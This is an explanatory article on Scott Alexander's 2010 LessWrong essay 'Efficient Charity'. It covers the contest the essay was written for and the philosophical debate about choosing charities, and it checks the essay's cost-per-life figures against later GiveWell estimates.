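# Scott Alexander's "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others..." (2010) and the case for effective giving

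## What is the essay, and why was it written?

*Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others...* is a short essay about how to choose between charities. Scott Alexander, who later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, posted it on the forum LessWrong on 24 December 2010 under the name Yvain. He wrote it for a small contest among LessWrong users. Alexander argues that people who give money to help others should choose a charity as carefully as they would make a decision about their own survival, and that most donors do not. The essay later became a common introduction to effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others and acts on them.

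LessWrong was then less than two years old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had started it as a group blog on human rationality, meaning the habits of thought that help people form true beliefs and reach their goals. He worked at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute had closer ties to LessWrong than any other organisation working on AI risk, and some LessWrong users donated to it.

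In 2010, writers on LessWrong called effective altruism "optimal philanthropy" or "efficient charity", both meaning giving so as to do the most good per dollar or per hour. The wiki article *Effective altruism* lists "efficient charity" among the labels used that year. The current name caught on around 2011 to 2012, although Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruist" in a 2007 post.

Alexander sends his readers to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. In a LessWrong discussion, Karnofsky thanked Yvain for drawing attention to GiveWell and wrote that it looked for the charities with the most "actual impact per marginal dollar". Marginal impact is the good done by the next dollar given. It can differ from the average over all dollars given, because a charity with an excellent record may have no use for more money. For health charities,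 it is usually expressed as a cost per life saved, the estimated spending needed to prevent one death. A more familiar measure was overhead, the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration and fundraising. Of the 2010 users who told GiveWell how they had heard of it, a quarter named word of mouth, about as many as named the media.

The essay opens with an explorer preparing for the Arctic on a small budget, who cannot afford a designer scarf because he needs the money for a parka. This illustrates opportunity cost, the value of the best thing given up when money or time is spent on something else. Alexander then turns to a British campaign in which 11,000 donors gave £550,000 to keep Turner's painting *The Blue Rigi* in a UK museum. He estimates that the same sum spent on better sanitation for African villages would have saved about 1,200 lives. He concludes that if donors want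 to help people, a single charity must be the best choice, the one that does the most good with each dollar. He concedes that finding it is hard, and he rejects comparing overhead as a shortcut. He also argues that a highly paid lawyer does more good by working and donating than by volunteering. He does not mind people giving for the warm glow, the good feeling a donor gets from giving, so long as they know they are buying a kind of entertainment.

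### Earlier writings

Much of this was already familiar to LessWrong readers. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued for decades that anyone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond has a similar duty to help children dying of poverty far away, because distance makes no moral difference. Alexander hardly touches Singer's question of whether people in rich countries must give. He assumes his readers already give and asks where their money should go. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook* (2015) opens with Singer's argument and includes Alexander's essay a few chapters later.

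Alexander draws more closely on two posts that Yudkowsky published on consecutive days in the spring of 2009. *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009) discusses an old puzzle about a lawyer who spends an hour serving at a soup kitchen, when the fee for an hour's legal work would have paid someone else to serve for five hours. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people get more done when each does the work in which their time is worth most and pays others to do the rest. Yudkowsky also treats money as a measure of how much people care about one thing relative to another. By this measure, a person who will spend $5 on a burrito but not on a particular cause cares more about the burrito than the cause.

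The next day, in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Yudkowsky dealt with motive. "Warm fuzzies" is LessWrong's name for warm glow, and the site's *Fuzzies* entry defines a fuzzy as an imaginary unit of it. A utilon is an imaginary unit of good done. Yudkowsky advises a new billionaire to buy fuzzies, status and utilons on three separate occasions, because he thinks a single gift that has to serve every purpose will serve them all badly. For fuzzies, the billionaire should give $10,000 anonymously to a struggling student. For status, they should give $100,000 to whatever charity is most fashionable and brag about it. Then, without considering fuzzies or status, they should find the charity that offers the greatest expected good per dollar and give it at least twenty times as much as they spent on fuzzies.

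Alexander's example of a lawyer picking up litter on a beach is recognisably adapted from Yudkowsky's lawyer, who volunteers at a soup kitchen. The two writers differ slightly on warm glow. Yudkowsky values the feeling because it restores his willpower and keeps him altruistic, whereas Alexander attributes it to a wish to seem good, if only to oneself. Alexander also extends the argument from an hour's overtime to a whole career. Taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income is now called earning to give. *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger*, another LessWrong post, counts this idea among the central insights of effective altruism and explains it with the same lawyer and soup kitchen.

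Alexander had also addressed the subject a few years earlier in a satire called "A Modest Proposal", which suggested pricing goods in dead children. Jeff Kaufman quotes its central passage in *Dead Child Currency* (2012). Charities could save a child for between $650 and $1,000, which Alexander rounds to $800, so an $800 laptop costs one dead child. He also designs a coin with a smiling child on the front and a tombstone on the back. In the comments under the 2010 essay, he remarked that the satire deals with opportunity cost more directly. A teacher of introductory microeconomics replied that he had since asked his students for the price of an iPad in dead children. The satire is memorable, but it is poorly suited to sending to a friend who is thinking of changing jobs.

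### The contest

The contest came about because of a friend of Roko Mijic, a LessWrong user. The friend was a management consultant with good earnings ahead of him who was thinking of leaving for eco-tourism because he wanted to make the world a better place. After arguing with him about it, Mijic looked for an article that made his own side of the case. He found none, so on 21 November 2010 he asked other users to write one. Three days later he repeated the call, with a deadline of 1 December and a $100 prize that a user called jsalvatier had offered to pay.

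He wanted fewer than 1,800 words and no LessWrong jargon, not even jargon explained by links. The intended readers were clever, had been to a good university or the equivalent, and already gave something to charity. His stated purpose was to persuade them to put more time into rationality when trying to do good. The brief did not mention AI or founding a movement. It listed five ideas, and Alexander's essay has a passage relevant to each.

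| Idea in Mijic's brief | Alexander's passage |
|---|---|
| Charity should aim at the most expected good (each possible outcome weighted by its probability) for a given amount of money or time, and should state it in numbers | £550,000 for a painting, or about 1,200 lives |
| Some charities do a thousand times more good than others, and ranking them by overhead is silly | Bed nets at $500 per child saved, antimalarial drugs at $5,000; an overpriced parka is still a better buy than a camera sold at cost |
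| Well-paid work plus donation usually beats working for a charity, which would have hired someone else anyway | The lawyer on the beach, and the lawyer who leaves the firm for a nonprofit |
| Instinct pulls donors towards signalling (giving in order to look good) and towards warm glow, which they should buy separately | The historian Sallust on Cato, who "preferred to be good, rather than to seem so" |
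| People have poor intuitions about allocating resources, and donors seldom see results from which they could learn | Thinking about opportunity cost comes naturally in the tundra and not in giving |

In places, the essay only loosely matches what Mijic asked for. Mijic speaks of a factor of a thousand, but Alexander's two malaria programmes differ by a factor of ten. Alexander says his lawyer should stay at the firm because of the money he would otherwise forgo. He leaves out Mijic's reason for preferring well-paid work, which is that the nonprofit would have filled the post anyway, so the lawyer would add only the difference between himself and the next applicant. The two arguments are independent, and the consultant would have needed to hear both. Alexander also says nothing about the lack of feedback, except that donors do not have the right mental habits. However, Mijic had promised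 some flexibility, and Alexander kept strictly to the ban on jargon, writing "warm glow" where a LessWrong regular would have put "warm fuzzies".

Alexander entered from a new account, Throwawayaccount_1, to keep the judging fair. He posted the essay as a comment and continued it in a reply when it exceeded the size limit. There were three other finalists. Louie wrote *How to Save the World*, a broad survey of the subject, and waitingforgodel wrote a story about greedy people who do more good than Mother Teresa. The last entry came from Jonah Sinick, under the username multifoliaterose, who posted it on 4 December, after the original deadline.

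Mijic admitted that he could not easily tell which article would do most to improve people's decisions. One reader proposed testing this by giving people from the target audience a questionnaire about philanthropy, having each of them read one article, repeating the questionnaire a week later, and awarding the prize to the article that produced the largest change. Mijic instead chose the winner himself, after hearing what LessWrong users thought. The prize is therefore good evidence that people who already accepted the argument liked the way Alexander put it, but it is no evidence of the essay's effect on outsiders such as the consultant.

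On 12 December Mijic declared Throwawayaccount_1 and multifoliaterose joint winners and asked jsalvatier to divide the money evenly between them. He also asked the winners to spend it on themselves, on ice cream or cinema tickets for instance, rather than give it to charity, because a custom of giving prizes away would make prizes a weaker incentive. One reader objected that he had not counted the money this custom would move from ice cream to charity. Sinick agreed with Mijic and kept his share.

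Mijic wanted the anonymous winner to identify himself, and readers tried to guess who it was. One gave Yvain a 40 per cent chance and Yudkowsky only 5 per cent, citing the lack of italics. Another had begun to suspect Yvain partway through the essay. Alexander said in the same thread that he had written it. Several people urged him to publish it as a separate post, and he did so on Christmas Eve. He thanked Mijic, Sinick and others for their help and for pestering him until he remembered.

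### The other winning entry

Sinick's *Efficient Charity* (2010) covers the same ground with almost no analogies. He discloses at the top that he had volunteered for GiveWell, and he works from published accounts. His main example is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to children with life-threatening illnesses. In 2009 it spent $203,865,550 and granted 13,471 wishes, or about $15,134 per wish. Two in five wishes were trips to Walt Disney World. The foundation spent 76 per cent of its revenue on its programmes, and Charity Navigator, a service that rated charities largely on such financial ratios, gave it the top rating.

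Sinick compares this with two other charities. Nurse-Family Partnership sends a nurse every week for about three years to women in the United States who are expecting or raising their first child. This costs $11,200 per family, and the children have fewer injuries and are better prepared for school. VillageReach, then GiveWell's first choice in global health, ran a pilot programme from 2002 to 2008 to improve medical supply lines in one province of Mozambique. The share of infants there who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 68.9 to 95.4 per cent. On what he calls conservative assumptions, Sinick estimates that the programme cost $545 per infant saved, so the price of one wish would save 27. He adds that VillageReach would still be the better choice if someone embezzled 95 per cent of its budget. He is right on this estimate, because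 the cost per life would rise to $10,900, still well below the price of a wish.

Sinick also comes closer to the two points in the brief that Alexander missed. On careers, he tells readers to compare the additional good they would do in a nonprofit job with the good their forgone income would do at the best charity they can find. The word "additional" allows for Mijic's other applicant, so Sinick thinks people with rare, useful skills and modest earning power should usually take the nonprofit job. On feedback, he quotes the economist William Easterly, who had objected to Singer that a donor, unlike someone standing beside the pond, pays a stranger on the other side of the world to wade in and cannot see whether the child comes out, and so has a duty to check.

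The two winners suit different readers. Alexander persuades people who may never have looked at a charity's accounts to accept a principle, and his Arctic explorer example would work just as well if every figure in the essay were wrong. Sinick's case depends on the VillageReach estimate, but a sceptic can go through it line by line. One commenter on Sinick's *Efficient Charity* called his worked examples "terrifically presented". Another reader, ranking the finalists, put Alexander's entry first and Sinick's in the bottom pair, and complained that Sinick begins with the evolution of generosity instead of going straight to Make-A-Wish.

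Later votes on LessWrong also favored Alexander's essay, which has 210 points to Sinick's 41 in the list of linked posts under *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*. Later accounts of the contest tend to mention only Alexander. In *$250 donation for best EA intro essay*, Tyler Alterman (2016) announced a new competition on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism and credited the earlier one with producing "Scott Alexander's now-classic article".

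## Does the argument for finding the best charity hold?

Alexander never lays his argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who spends money on one thing gives up whatever else the money would have bought.
2. So a person with one goal and a limited budget should buy whatever serves that goal best. An explorer who wants to survive the Arctic buys the parka and leaves the scarf.
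3. Most donors say that their goal is to help people.
4. Some ways of spending money help people far more than others. Alexander contrasts *The Blue Rigi* with the African sanitation that the same money could have bought.
5. So donors who mean what they say should look for the charity that helps people most per dollar, and give to that one.

The conclusion applies only to people who have the goal in step 3, and in *Efficient Charity* Alexander lets them decide what counts as help. For $100, one charity might raise forty children's marks by a letter grade, another might prevent a fatal case of tuberculosis, and another might save twenty acres of rainforest. He insists that donors rank these outcomes but does not rank them himself. Once they have done so, he thinks choosing between two malaria programmes is as objective as choosing between identical televisions at $500 and $5,000.

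The Arctic analogy obscures a difficulty in step 2. An explorer has a single goal because all their other goals depend on staying alive, and they suffer the consequences of a bad choice themselves. A donor's bad choice harms a stranger, so nothing forces the donor to care about only one thing. Alexander uses moral pressure instead. He invokes the commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself, and he writes that the painting stays in its museum while "a thousand people are dead". A reader could accept all five steps and still feel that these lines add a further claim, that the reader ought to have the goal at all.

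### Objections from the first readers

One commenter objected that without the campaign, the Turner painting's donors would probably have spent the money on themselves, not on sanitation. Almost any purchase in a rich country looks bad beside African sanitation, and at worst the campaign moved money from private luxuries to a public one. The commenter also worried that people who give nothing would read the essay and feel superior to people who had at least given to a museum.

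The commenter is right about what the donors would probably have done, but opportunity cost depends on the best thing they could have done, and it applies to their lunches as much as to the painting. The essay is weaker when Alexander says that 11,000 people "accidentally decided" a picture was worth more than a thousand lives. None of them had £550,000 to allocate. The average gift was £50, and by his own figures about that much could have given a disabled person one more year of normal life. Each donor gave up the chance to provide that year, which is still a great deal to give up for a small share in a painting.

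Another commenter defended the art lovers directly, arguing that people value both paintings and helping others, and that a person might get similar satisfaction from a picture for the guest room, a gift to a museum and vaccines for Africa. The commenter said Alexander had assumed, without saying so, that charity is more moral than other spending, and that economies would collapse if everyone lived by that idea.

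Alexander answered that the essay was mostly a how-to guide. He meant "best charity" in the same sense as "best Arctic survival gear", which is the best for the purpose the reader presumably has. Anyone who would rather have lattes or art has no use for a guide to helping people. He also distinguished between sorting actions by their causes and by their effects. A gift to a museum and a gift for vaccines may come from the same warm feeling, but someone who wants to help should ask only how many people each gift helps. He had nothing more to say to donors who understood that the choice was between a child's life and a thousandth of a painting and still chose the painting, but he guessed that few would make that choice.

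A third commenter asked whether she should feel guilty for supporting public radio when she could just as easily have cut her cable bill. Alexander admitted that the question confused him too, but his reply saves the argument by narrowing it. He said the essay takes people's desires as given and corrects "one particularly obvious mistake" in pursuing them. It does not tell anyone how much to desire other people's welfare.

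### If giving is optional, is the choice of charity optional too?

Philosophers have since considered the stronger claim that giving to an ineffective charity can be wrong even when keeping the money would not be. Theron Pummer argues in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) that this is often the case. He had asked at least three hundred people about it, and about half found it plausible that a person who is free not to give is also free to give wherever they like.

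In Pummer's counterexample, one runaway train is heading for a single stranger and another for a hundred. A bystander can stop either train, but not both, by sacrificing an arm. Most people would agree that the bystander may keep the arm. Yet it seems wrong to give up the arm to save the one when the same sacrifice would save the hundred. Pummer derives the principle that, all else being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the alternative requires no greater sacrifice from the agent.

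Pummer argues that a donor who cares deeply about blindness loses something by giving to a cancer charity instead. This loss may justify giving to a blindness charity, but not to just any blindness charity. He cites the common comparison in which $40,000 either trains one guide dog in the United States or pays for surgery that restores sight to two thousand people in Africa. A slight preference also doesn't justify a much worse gift. If the bystander would lose an arm by saving the one, and would lose an arm and get a mild sore throat by saving the hundred, saving the one would still be wrong. Pummer also allows that there may be no single best charity, only an "upper set" whose members are too close or too different to rank. Alexander's claim that there is "only one best charity" is therefore stronger than the argument needs.

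Jeff McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, doubts that ordinary giving resembles such rescues. He discusses Leona Helmsley, an American who left most of a fortune of $3 billion to $8 billion to a trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. He compares her with a rescuer in an example by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, can carry only one, and brings out the bird. McMahan agrees that this is wrong, because she has already taken the risk and could save the child without further sacrifice. He then changes the example so that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, and she has time to use only one. Now she must choose before she takes the risk. McMahan, who considers himself an advocate of effective altruism, cannot explain why saving the bird would be wrong here if saving neither is permissible.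 He says donors are in the same position, since they choose a charity before they give the money.

But Pummer's bystander also chooses a track before losing the arm, and it still seems wrong to save the one, so the order of choice and sacrifice probably does not settle the matter. McMahan's other point, that Helmsley cared about dogs and would have given something up by helping people instead, is harder to answer. In the case of *The Blue Rigi*, it gives a donor who loves Turner a partial defence, but not a donor who would have been just as happy giving to a hospital.

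Any such duty also has an awkward consequence, which Joe Horton set out in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Two children are in danger, and you can save one or both by sacrificing your arms. You are allowed to refuse, but saving only one would be wrong, since saving the other requires no further sacrifice. It seems to follow that someone who will not save both should save neither, which is absurd. By the same reasoning, donors who will not give to the best charity should keep their money rather than give it to a second-rate one. Horton's solution is that being willing to make the sacrifice for one child obliges a person to save both.

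In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer objects that on Horton's view nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond their duty, because being willing to make the sacrifice makes it a duty. He proposes instead that if you are not going to save both, you may save one. To test this, he imagines someone who can save a hundred children by dying horribly, or can die the same death and also save another child's foot. Ignoring the foot would be wrong, but it doesn't follow that someone who is going to ignore it must let the hundred die.

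Thomas Sinclair has attacked the whole approach. According to Horton and Pummer's *Suboptimal charity*, he argued earlier that their view has counterintuitive implications and relies on a broadly consequentialist framework, one that judges acts by their results. They reply that people who reject consequentialism can accept a revised version of their arguments. In his later book *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer argues that many people must devote at least a tenth of their time and money to helping others, and that those who do only the minimum must spend it in the most cost-effective way. Sinclair answers in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024) that leaving a child to drown is wrong because the bystander has registered the child's plight and failed to respond. A cyclist who does not notice a child slipping through a school gate towards a river has not done the same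 wrong, and Sinclair thinks most potential donors are more like the cyclist. This may excuse people who have never thought about malaria, but it is a much weaker excuse for those who have read Alexander.

Berg (2024) argues in *Why Ten Percent?* that effective altruists have been strict about where to give but much looser about how much, often assuming with little argument that 10 per cent of earnings is enough. Alexander's essay has the same imbalance, but it is easier to defend because he claims only that donors who choose badly fail by their own standards.

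### One charity or several?

The economist Steven Landsburg had argued in the online magazine Slate that if there is a best charity, a donor should give only to that one. In a passage that one commenter quoted under *Efficient Charity*, he says that giving $100 to CARE, which fights hunger, amounts to judging CARE worthier than the American Cancer Society, and that the donor must then apply the same judgement to the next $100.

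If one charity saves two lives per $1,000 and another saves one, a donor with $1,000 saves two lives by giving it all to the first and one and a half by splitting it equally. Every dollar moved to the second lowers the total, as long as the gift is too small to change either rate.

A commenter objected that donors should hedge because they cannot be sure which charity is best. Investors spread their money across shares to protect themselves from ruin. A donor who splits a gift becomes more certain of having done some good, but that certainty mainly comforts the donor. Giving all the money to the charity with the highest expected value still helps the most people in expectation. Donors who want the comfort can seek it separately, as Yudkowsky advised.

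The argument changes when the sums are large enough to affect the cost of saving a life. One commenter supposed that donors keep funding nets until saving another life costs $700 instead of $500, while digging a well would save one for $600. The next dollar should then go to wells, though in practice donors should switch as soon as nets pass $600 per life. A foundation with hundreds of millions to spend may reach such a point by itself, so it has good reason to fund several charities, while someone giving $500 almost never does.

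Small donors can still overfund a charity together if they all act on the same advice at once. Another commenter imagined $1 billion in donations, of which $200 million would ideally go to nets and the rest to wells. If every donor chose the same programme, it would get too much and the other would get nothing. Each donor could instead choose nets with a probability of one in five, or give a fifth of their donation to nets and the rest to wells. If donations arrive gradually and charities report their needs promptly, later donors can adjust. But reports can lag. One reader gave to VillageReach minutes before a GiveWell newsletter announced that the charity had nearly closed its funding gap.

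Karnofsky made a similar point in a comment thread that had turned to blood donation. One commenter estimated that donated blood saved an average of one life for every 32 pints, based on the 16 million donations made in the United States in 2006 and a guess that blood products saved about half a million lives a year. But the commenter thought that one *more* pint would save fewer than 0.00001 lives, and a doctor in the thread confirmed that supply already met demand. Karnofsky replied that everyone could sensibly follow the rule of giving blood only when supplies were low enough for another donation to matter. He added that GiveWell applies the same reasoning to donations of money.

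Marginal reasoning can mislead when a programme's benefits don't grow smoothly with its scale. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) sympathise with the movement but argue that its methods of assessment assume smooth growth, which is often false. If a clinic needs $1 million to open and raises only $900,000, it treats no one. A donor to such a project needs to know how likely it is to reach its target, and an estimate of lives saved per dollar may be badly misleading.

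### How far to trust an estimate

All of this assumes that donors know roughly how much good each charity does. In an August 2011 LessWrong post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, Karnofsky argued that donors should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what they would have expected before seeing it, and should give the prior more weight the rougher the estimate is.

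Suppose a donor expects a typical charity to save 2 lives per $10,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Then someone estimates that a particular charity saves 20, which is what Alexander's figure of $500 per child for bed nets implies. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the donor should average the two numbers, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

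- If the estimate's error is 1, both numbers have a weight of 1, and the adjusted value is (2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11 lives.
- If the error is 9, the estimate has a weight of only 1/81, and the adjusted value is about 2.2 lives.

A charity with a modest estimate can therefore rank above one with a spectacular estimate. If careful trials show that a rival saves 4 lives per $10,000, with an error of 0.5, its adjusted value is 3.6, well above the spectacular charity's 2.2. Uncertainty changes which charity looks best, but it gives a small donor no reason to split the gift.

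The result depends heavily on the prior. In this example, a charity that really saved 20 lives would be 18 standard deviations above the average, which is almost impossible under a bell curve. Mijic's brief assumed that some charities do a thousand times more good than others. If he was right, the true distribution has a long upper tail, and a donor should discount a high estimate much less. Karnofsky's method is sound, but its users still have to decide how rare excellent charities are. The question became contentious when LessWrong users applied his argument to the Singularity Institute.

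### The lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour

Alexander's lawyer can spend an hour picking up litter on a beach, or he can work that hour and donate his $1,000 fee. The fee would pay a hundred people $10 each to clean for an hour, and they would remove a hundred times as much litter as he could alone. The same $1,000 would save two people if he gave it to a malaria charity at Alexander's price of $500 a life. This comparison assumes that the lawyer can sell an extra hour whenever he likes and give away all the money, which a salaried lawyer often cannot do. But even a tenth of the fee would pay for ten hours of cleaning.

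Several readers of *Efficient Charity* asked how the donor earns the money. One described a lawyer on $250,000 a year who sends two innocent people to prison for six years each, then gives $5,000 to a mosquito net charity and saves ten lives. Another reader valued the twelve years in prison at $648,000 in lost American wages and prison costs. The ten people saved would live 450 more years between them, which the reader valued at $190,800 using Liberia's income per head of $424, so by this calculation the lawyer did more harm than good. That result depends entirely on valuing people by their income. If years of life are counted equally, the lawyer takes away 12 and adds 450. Many people would still condemn him, because they think imprisoning the innocent is wrong however many years of life the donation adds. Alexander does not discuss the point, and Pummer sets it aside in his argument about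 giving by assuming that the charities do no harm.

Another commenter pointed out that if this lawyer refused the work, someone else would take it. On that reasoning, he is responsible only for any harm beyond what his replacement would do, and his replacement would probably give less to charity. This is Mijic's point about nonprofit jobs, applied to harmful ones. The consideration is real, but it is also convenient for the lawyer, and another reader warned that people are good at finding reasons why something unethical that makes them rich is for the best.

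Charities also need capable staff. One commenter argued that if every talented person earned money and donated it, the least able would be left to run the charities and would waste much of the money. Others answered that few people follow Alexander's advice, so one more donor is still worth more than one more volunteer, and that a charity can hire a lawyer when it needs one. These replies hold while money is scarcer than capable staff. Once a field has plenty of donors and few people able to run good programmes, an able person may do more good by working for a charity. Alexander allows for such cases ("Unless it's one HELL of a nonprofit") but treats them as rare.

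The most practical doubt is whether the lawyer would keep giving. He went to the beach for the warm glow, and if someone explains this to him, he may stop going without ever starting to donate. One commenter said the argument had led them to give up on charity. Others said that meeting the people they helped had kept them involved. These are anecdotes, and they point toward Yudkowsky's advice to buy fuzzies separately. An hour a month on the beach costs the lawyer $12,000 a year in fees, which is worth it if that hour is what keeps him donating $100,000.

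80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the effective altruism movement, did much to popularise earning to give after its launch in 2011. But in 2015 it said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. It now presents earning to give as one option among several, best suited to people who are a good fit for a high-earning job, and warns against taking a harmful job to fund donations.

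## Are its figures right, and do donors behave as it says?

Alexander credits his malaria prices to GiveWell without linking to a page, but they match a table of health programmes in GiveWell (2009). GiveWell estimated that preventing one death cost $182 to $1,126 with insecticide-treated nets, and about $5,450 with drugs for people who already had malaria. Alexander's $500 is a fair choice from the first range, and his $5,000 is the second figure rounded down. He was less careful with diarrhoea. GiveWell's estimate of about $5,000 per death was for water infrastructure, and GiveWell warned that "even clean water may not lead to significant health impact". Alexander gives this figure as the price of saving a child from diarrhoeal disease by any means, and later as the price at a charity that supplies antidiarrhoeal drugs, though the table has no estimate for those drugs.

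According to its early report on nets, GiveWell took the range from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 reference work that put nets at $5 to $31 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), or year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. GiveWell converted this into a cost per death, in effect multiplying by about 36. The same multiplication turns its figure of about $150 per DALY for malaria drugs into $5,450. Researchers who evaluated a net distribution programme in the Gambia estimated that it had prevented one death for every $600 spent, which is similar to GiveWell's estimate for nets. So $500 was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2010.

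In September 2011, GiveWell confirmed several errors in the reference work's estimates for deworming and began to reconsider using any figure whose full calculations were not public. The errors were not in the estimate for nets, but outsiders could not check that calculation either. By December, GiveWell had stopped relying on the reference work for its final recommendations.

### What a life costs now

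GiveWell's next full report on nets, from around 2012, put the cost at just under $2,300 per life saved. That year GiveWell also asked one of its staff, apparently the Jonah Sinick who had shared Mijic's prize, to look for mistakes in its work. It reported that he had found some reason to think its estimate was unrealistically low, because the trials of nets might not reflect how much malaria there was elsewhere. After investigating, GiveWell kept the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets, as its top charity, but saw the episode as another example of how hard it is to be confident in any estimate of the cost per life saved.

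By 2015 the figure was $3,340. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets* explains that GiveWell had by then allowed for lower child mortality, mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, wasted nets and nets that families already owned.

GiveWell's *Why is it so expensive to save lives?* (2021) explains how a net can cost $4.50 and a life a thousand times as much:

1. A donation of $4,500 buys and distributes about 1,000 nets, of which people use 795.
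2. Those nets protect 1,431 people, about 12 of whom would otherwise die each year from any cause.
3. The nets reduce this to 11.4 deaths a year, which comes to 1.3 lives saved while the nets last.
4. Some of the nets would have reached people anyway with other funders' money, so the donation saves about one life.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the nets GiveWell funded in 2022 to 2024. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives a newer estimate for one country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for nets there, and expects it to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Saving a life costs less there because malaria kills an estimated 0.88 per cent of the country's under-fives each year, compared with 0.25 per cent in Zambia.

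This estimate is still rough. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If deaths prevented vary in proportion, the cost per life saved would range from about $3,200 to $12,200. One of GiveWell's main worries is that other funders will give less in response to such a large grant. The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell already counts only 46 million as additional because the Global Fund, the usual main funder, would otherwise have bought some. The Against Malaria Foundation also has little experience of running distributions, and the extra campaigns may overload the national malaria programme.

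Inflation explains only a small part of the rise, since $500 in 2010 is worth roughly $750 today. Most of the rise comes from better accounting and changed conditions. Karnofsky told donors to expect this kind of correction when a rough estimate looks spectacular.

Alexander's lawyer can no longer save two people with the $1,000 he earns in an hour. At $5,500 a life, he has to work five and a half hours to save one. An hour's fee still buys about 165 nets, so he still does far more good by working than by picking up litter on the beach. The change matters more to an ordinary donor. Someone who gave $500 in 2010 could believe they had saved a child, but the same gift now covers only about a tenth of the cost of saving a life.

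### The painting

Alexander gets the totals for *The Blue Rigi* right but some of the details wrong. According to Tate's *Turner’s Blue Rigi Saved for the Nation* (2007), the public appeal raised over £550,000 from more than 11,000 people in just over five weeks. Not all the donors were British, since the National Heritage Memorial Fund mentions gifts from countries including Singapore, Japan and Russia. "Buy a Brushstroke", which Alexander takes as the name of the whole campaign, was a scheme for sponsoring brushstrokes at £5 each. It raised only £73,281, as ArtsJournal (2007) reported.

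The public also paid for only about a ninth of the painting. It cost £4.95 million, of which the museum found £2 million and the Art Fund, a charity, gave £500,000. The National Heritage Memorial Fund, which is publicly funded, agreed to cover the rest, up to £1.95 million. After that, further gifts from the public mainly reduced the heritage fund's share, by about £50,000 in the end, so people who gave in the last few days did more to save the fund money than to secure the painting. Alexander could have made a stronger case about opportunity cost by asking what else the institutions might have done with their £4.4 million.

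His figure of 1,200 lives is the weakest number in the essay. It implies a cost of £458 per life, or about $710 at the exchange rate of December 2010. He attributes the figure to "the latest statistics" on village sanitation but gives no reference, so a reader cannot tell what the statistics measured. It also fits badly with his own estimate that water infrastructure costs $5,000 for each death from diarrhoea it prevents. Better sanitation saves lives largely by preventing diarrhoeal disease, and at that rate the money for the painting would have saved about 170 people. Both figures could be right if latrines prevented deaths at a seventh of the cost of water infrastructure, but he gives no reason to think so.

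Alexander's example would have been better with bed nets. At his price of $500 per life, the same money would have saved about 1,700 people, and at $5,500 about 155. A donor who would choose a thousand lives over a painting would presumably also choose 155, so Alexander's conclusion does not depend on the mistake.

His other claim about these donors, that $50 could give someone a year free of blindness or limb deformity, has better support. In the 2009 table, $100 spent on drugs for river blindness prevented 2.5 to 14 years of blindness, and the same sum spent on lymphatic filariasis prevented 15 to 85 years of swollen limbs. Those were best-case figures, but Alexander claimed a smaller benefit per dollar than most of them.

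### Do the large differences remain?

The charity evaluator GiveWell said in *Cost-effectiveness of nets vs. deworming vs. cash transfers* (2012) that it cared greatly about large, robust differences between programmes but did not take the estimates literally. By that standard, Alexander's advice would stay the same if every price rose tenfold, but the prices have not all changed by the same proportion.

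| Comparison | In 2010 | At GiveWell's recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nets against malaria drugs | Nets ten times cheaper per life | Nets $5,500, preventive drugs $4,000 |
| An hour of the lawyer's work | Two lives | About a fifth of a life |
| The public's gifts for *The Blue Rigi* | 1,200 lives, through sanitation | About 155 lives, through nets |
| One Make-A-Wish wish, at $15,134 | 27 lives, on Sinick's estimate for VillageReach | Nearly three lives, through nets |

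In the first row, the drugs that GiveWell now recommends go to healthy children during the four months when malaria is most common, while the 2009 estimate was for treating people who were already ill. The old comparison between nets and drugs may still hold for treatment. But a donor who learned from the essay that nets are the "objectively right answer" and drugs the wrong one would now pass over a programme that looks slightly better than nets.

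GiveWell's four top programmes range from $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, a gap that means little when the estimate for a single grant could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The gap is small partly because GiveWell recommends only programmes that pass a high bar. The last two rows suggest that the differences between those programmes and the rest of what people give to are still large, though much smaller than Alexander and Sinick thought. Since its 2013 reprint, *Efficient Charity* has included a note that the estimates have changed and that current ones are available from GiveWell.

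### Overhead

To show that overhead is a poor guide, Alexander compares a net charity that saves a life for $500 and has 50 per cent overhead with a diarrhoea charity that saves a life for $5,000 and has none. He says that $10,000 would save ten lives at the first and two at the second. A commenter on *Efficient Charity* asked whether the first number should be twenty. Ten is right if the $500 covers only the nets and their delivery, because half of the donation then goes on overhead. If the $500 already includes overhead, the donation saves twenty lives, and the diarrhoea charity still saves two.

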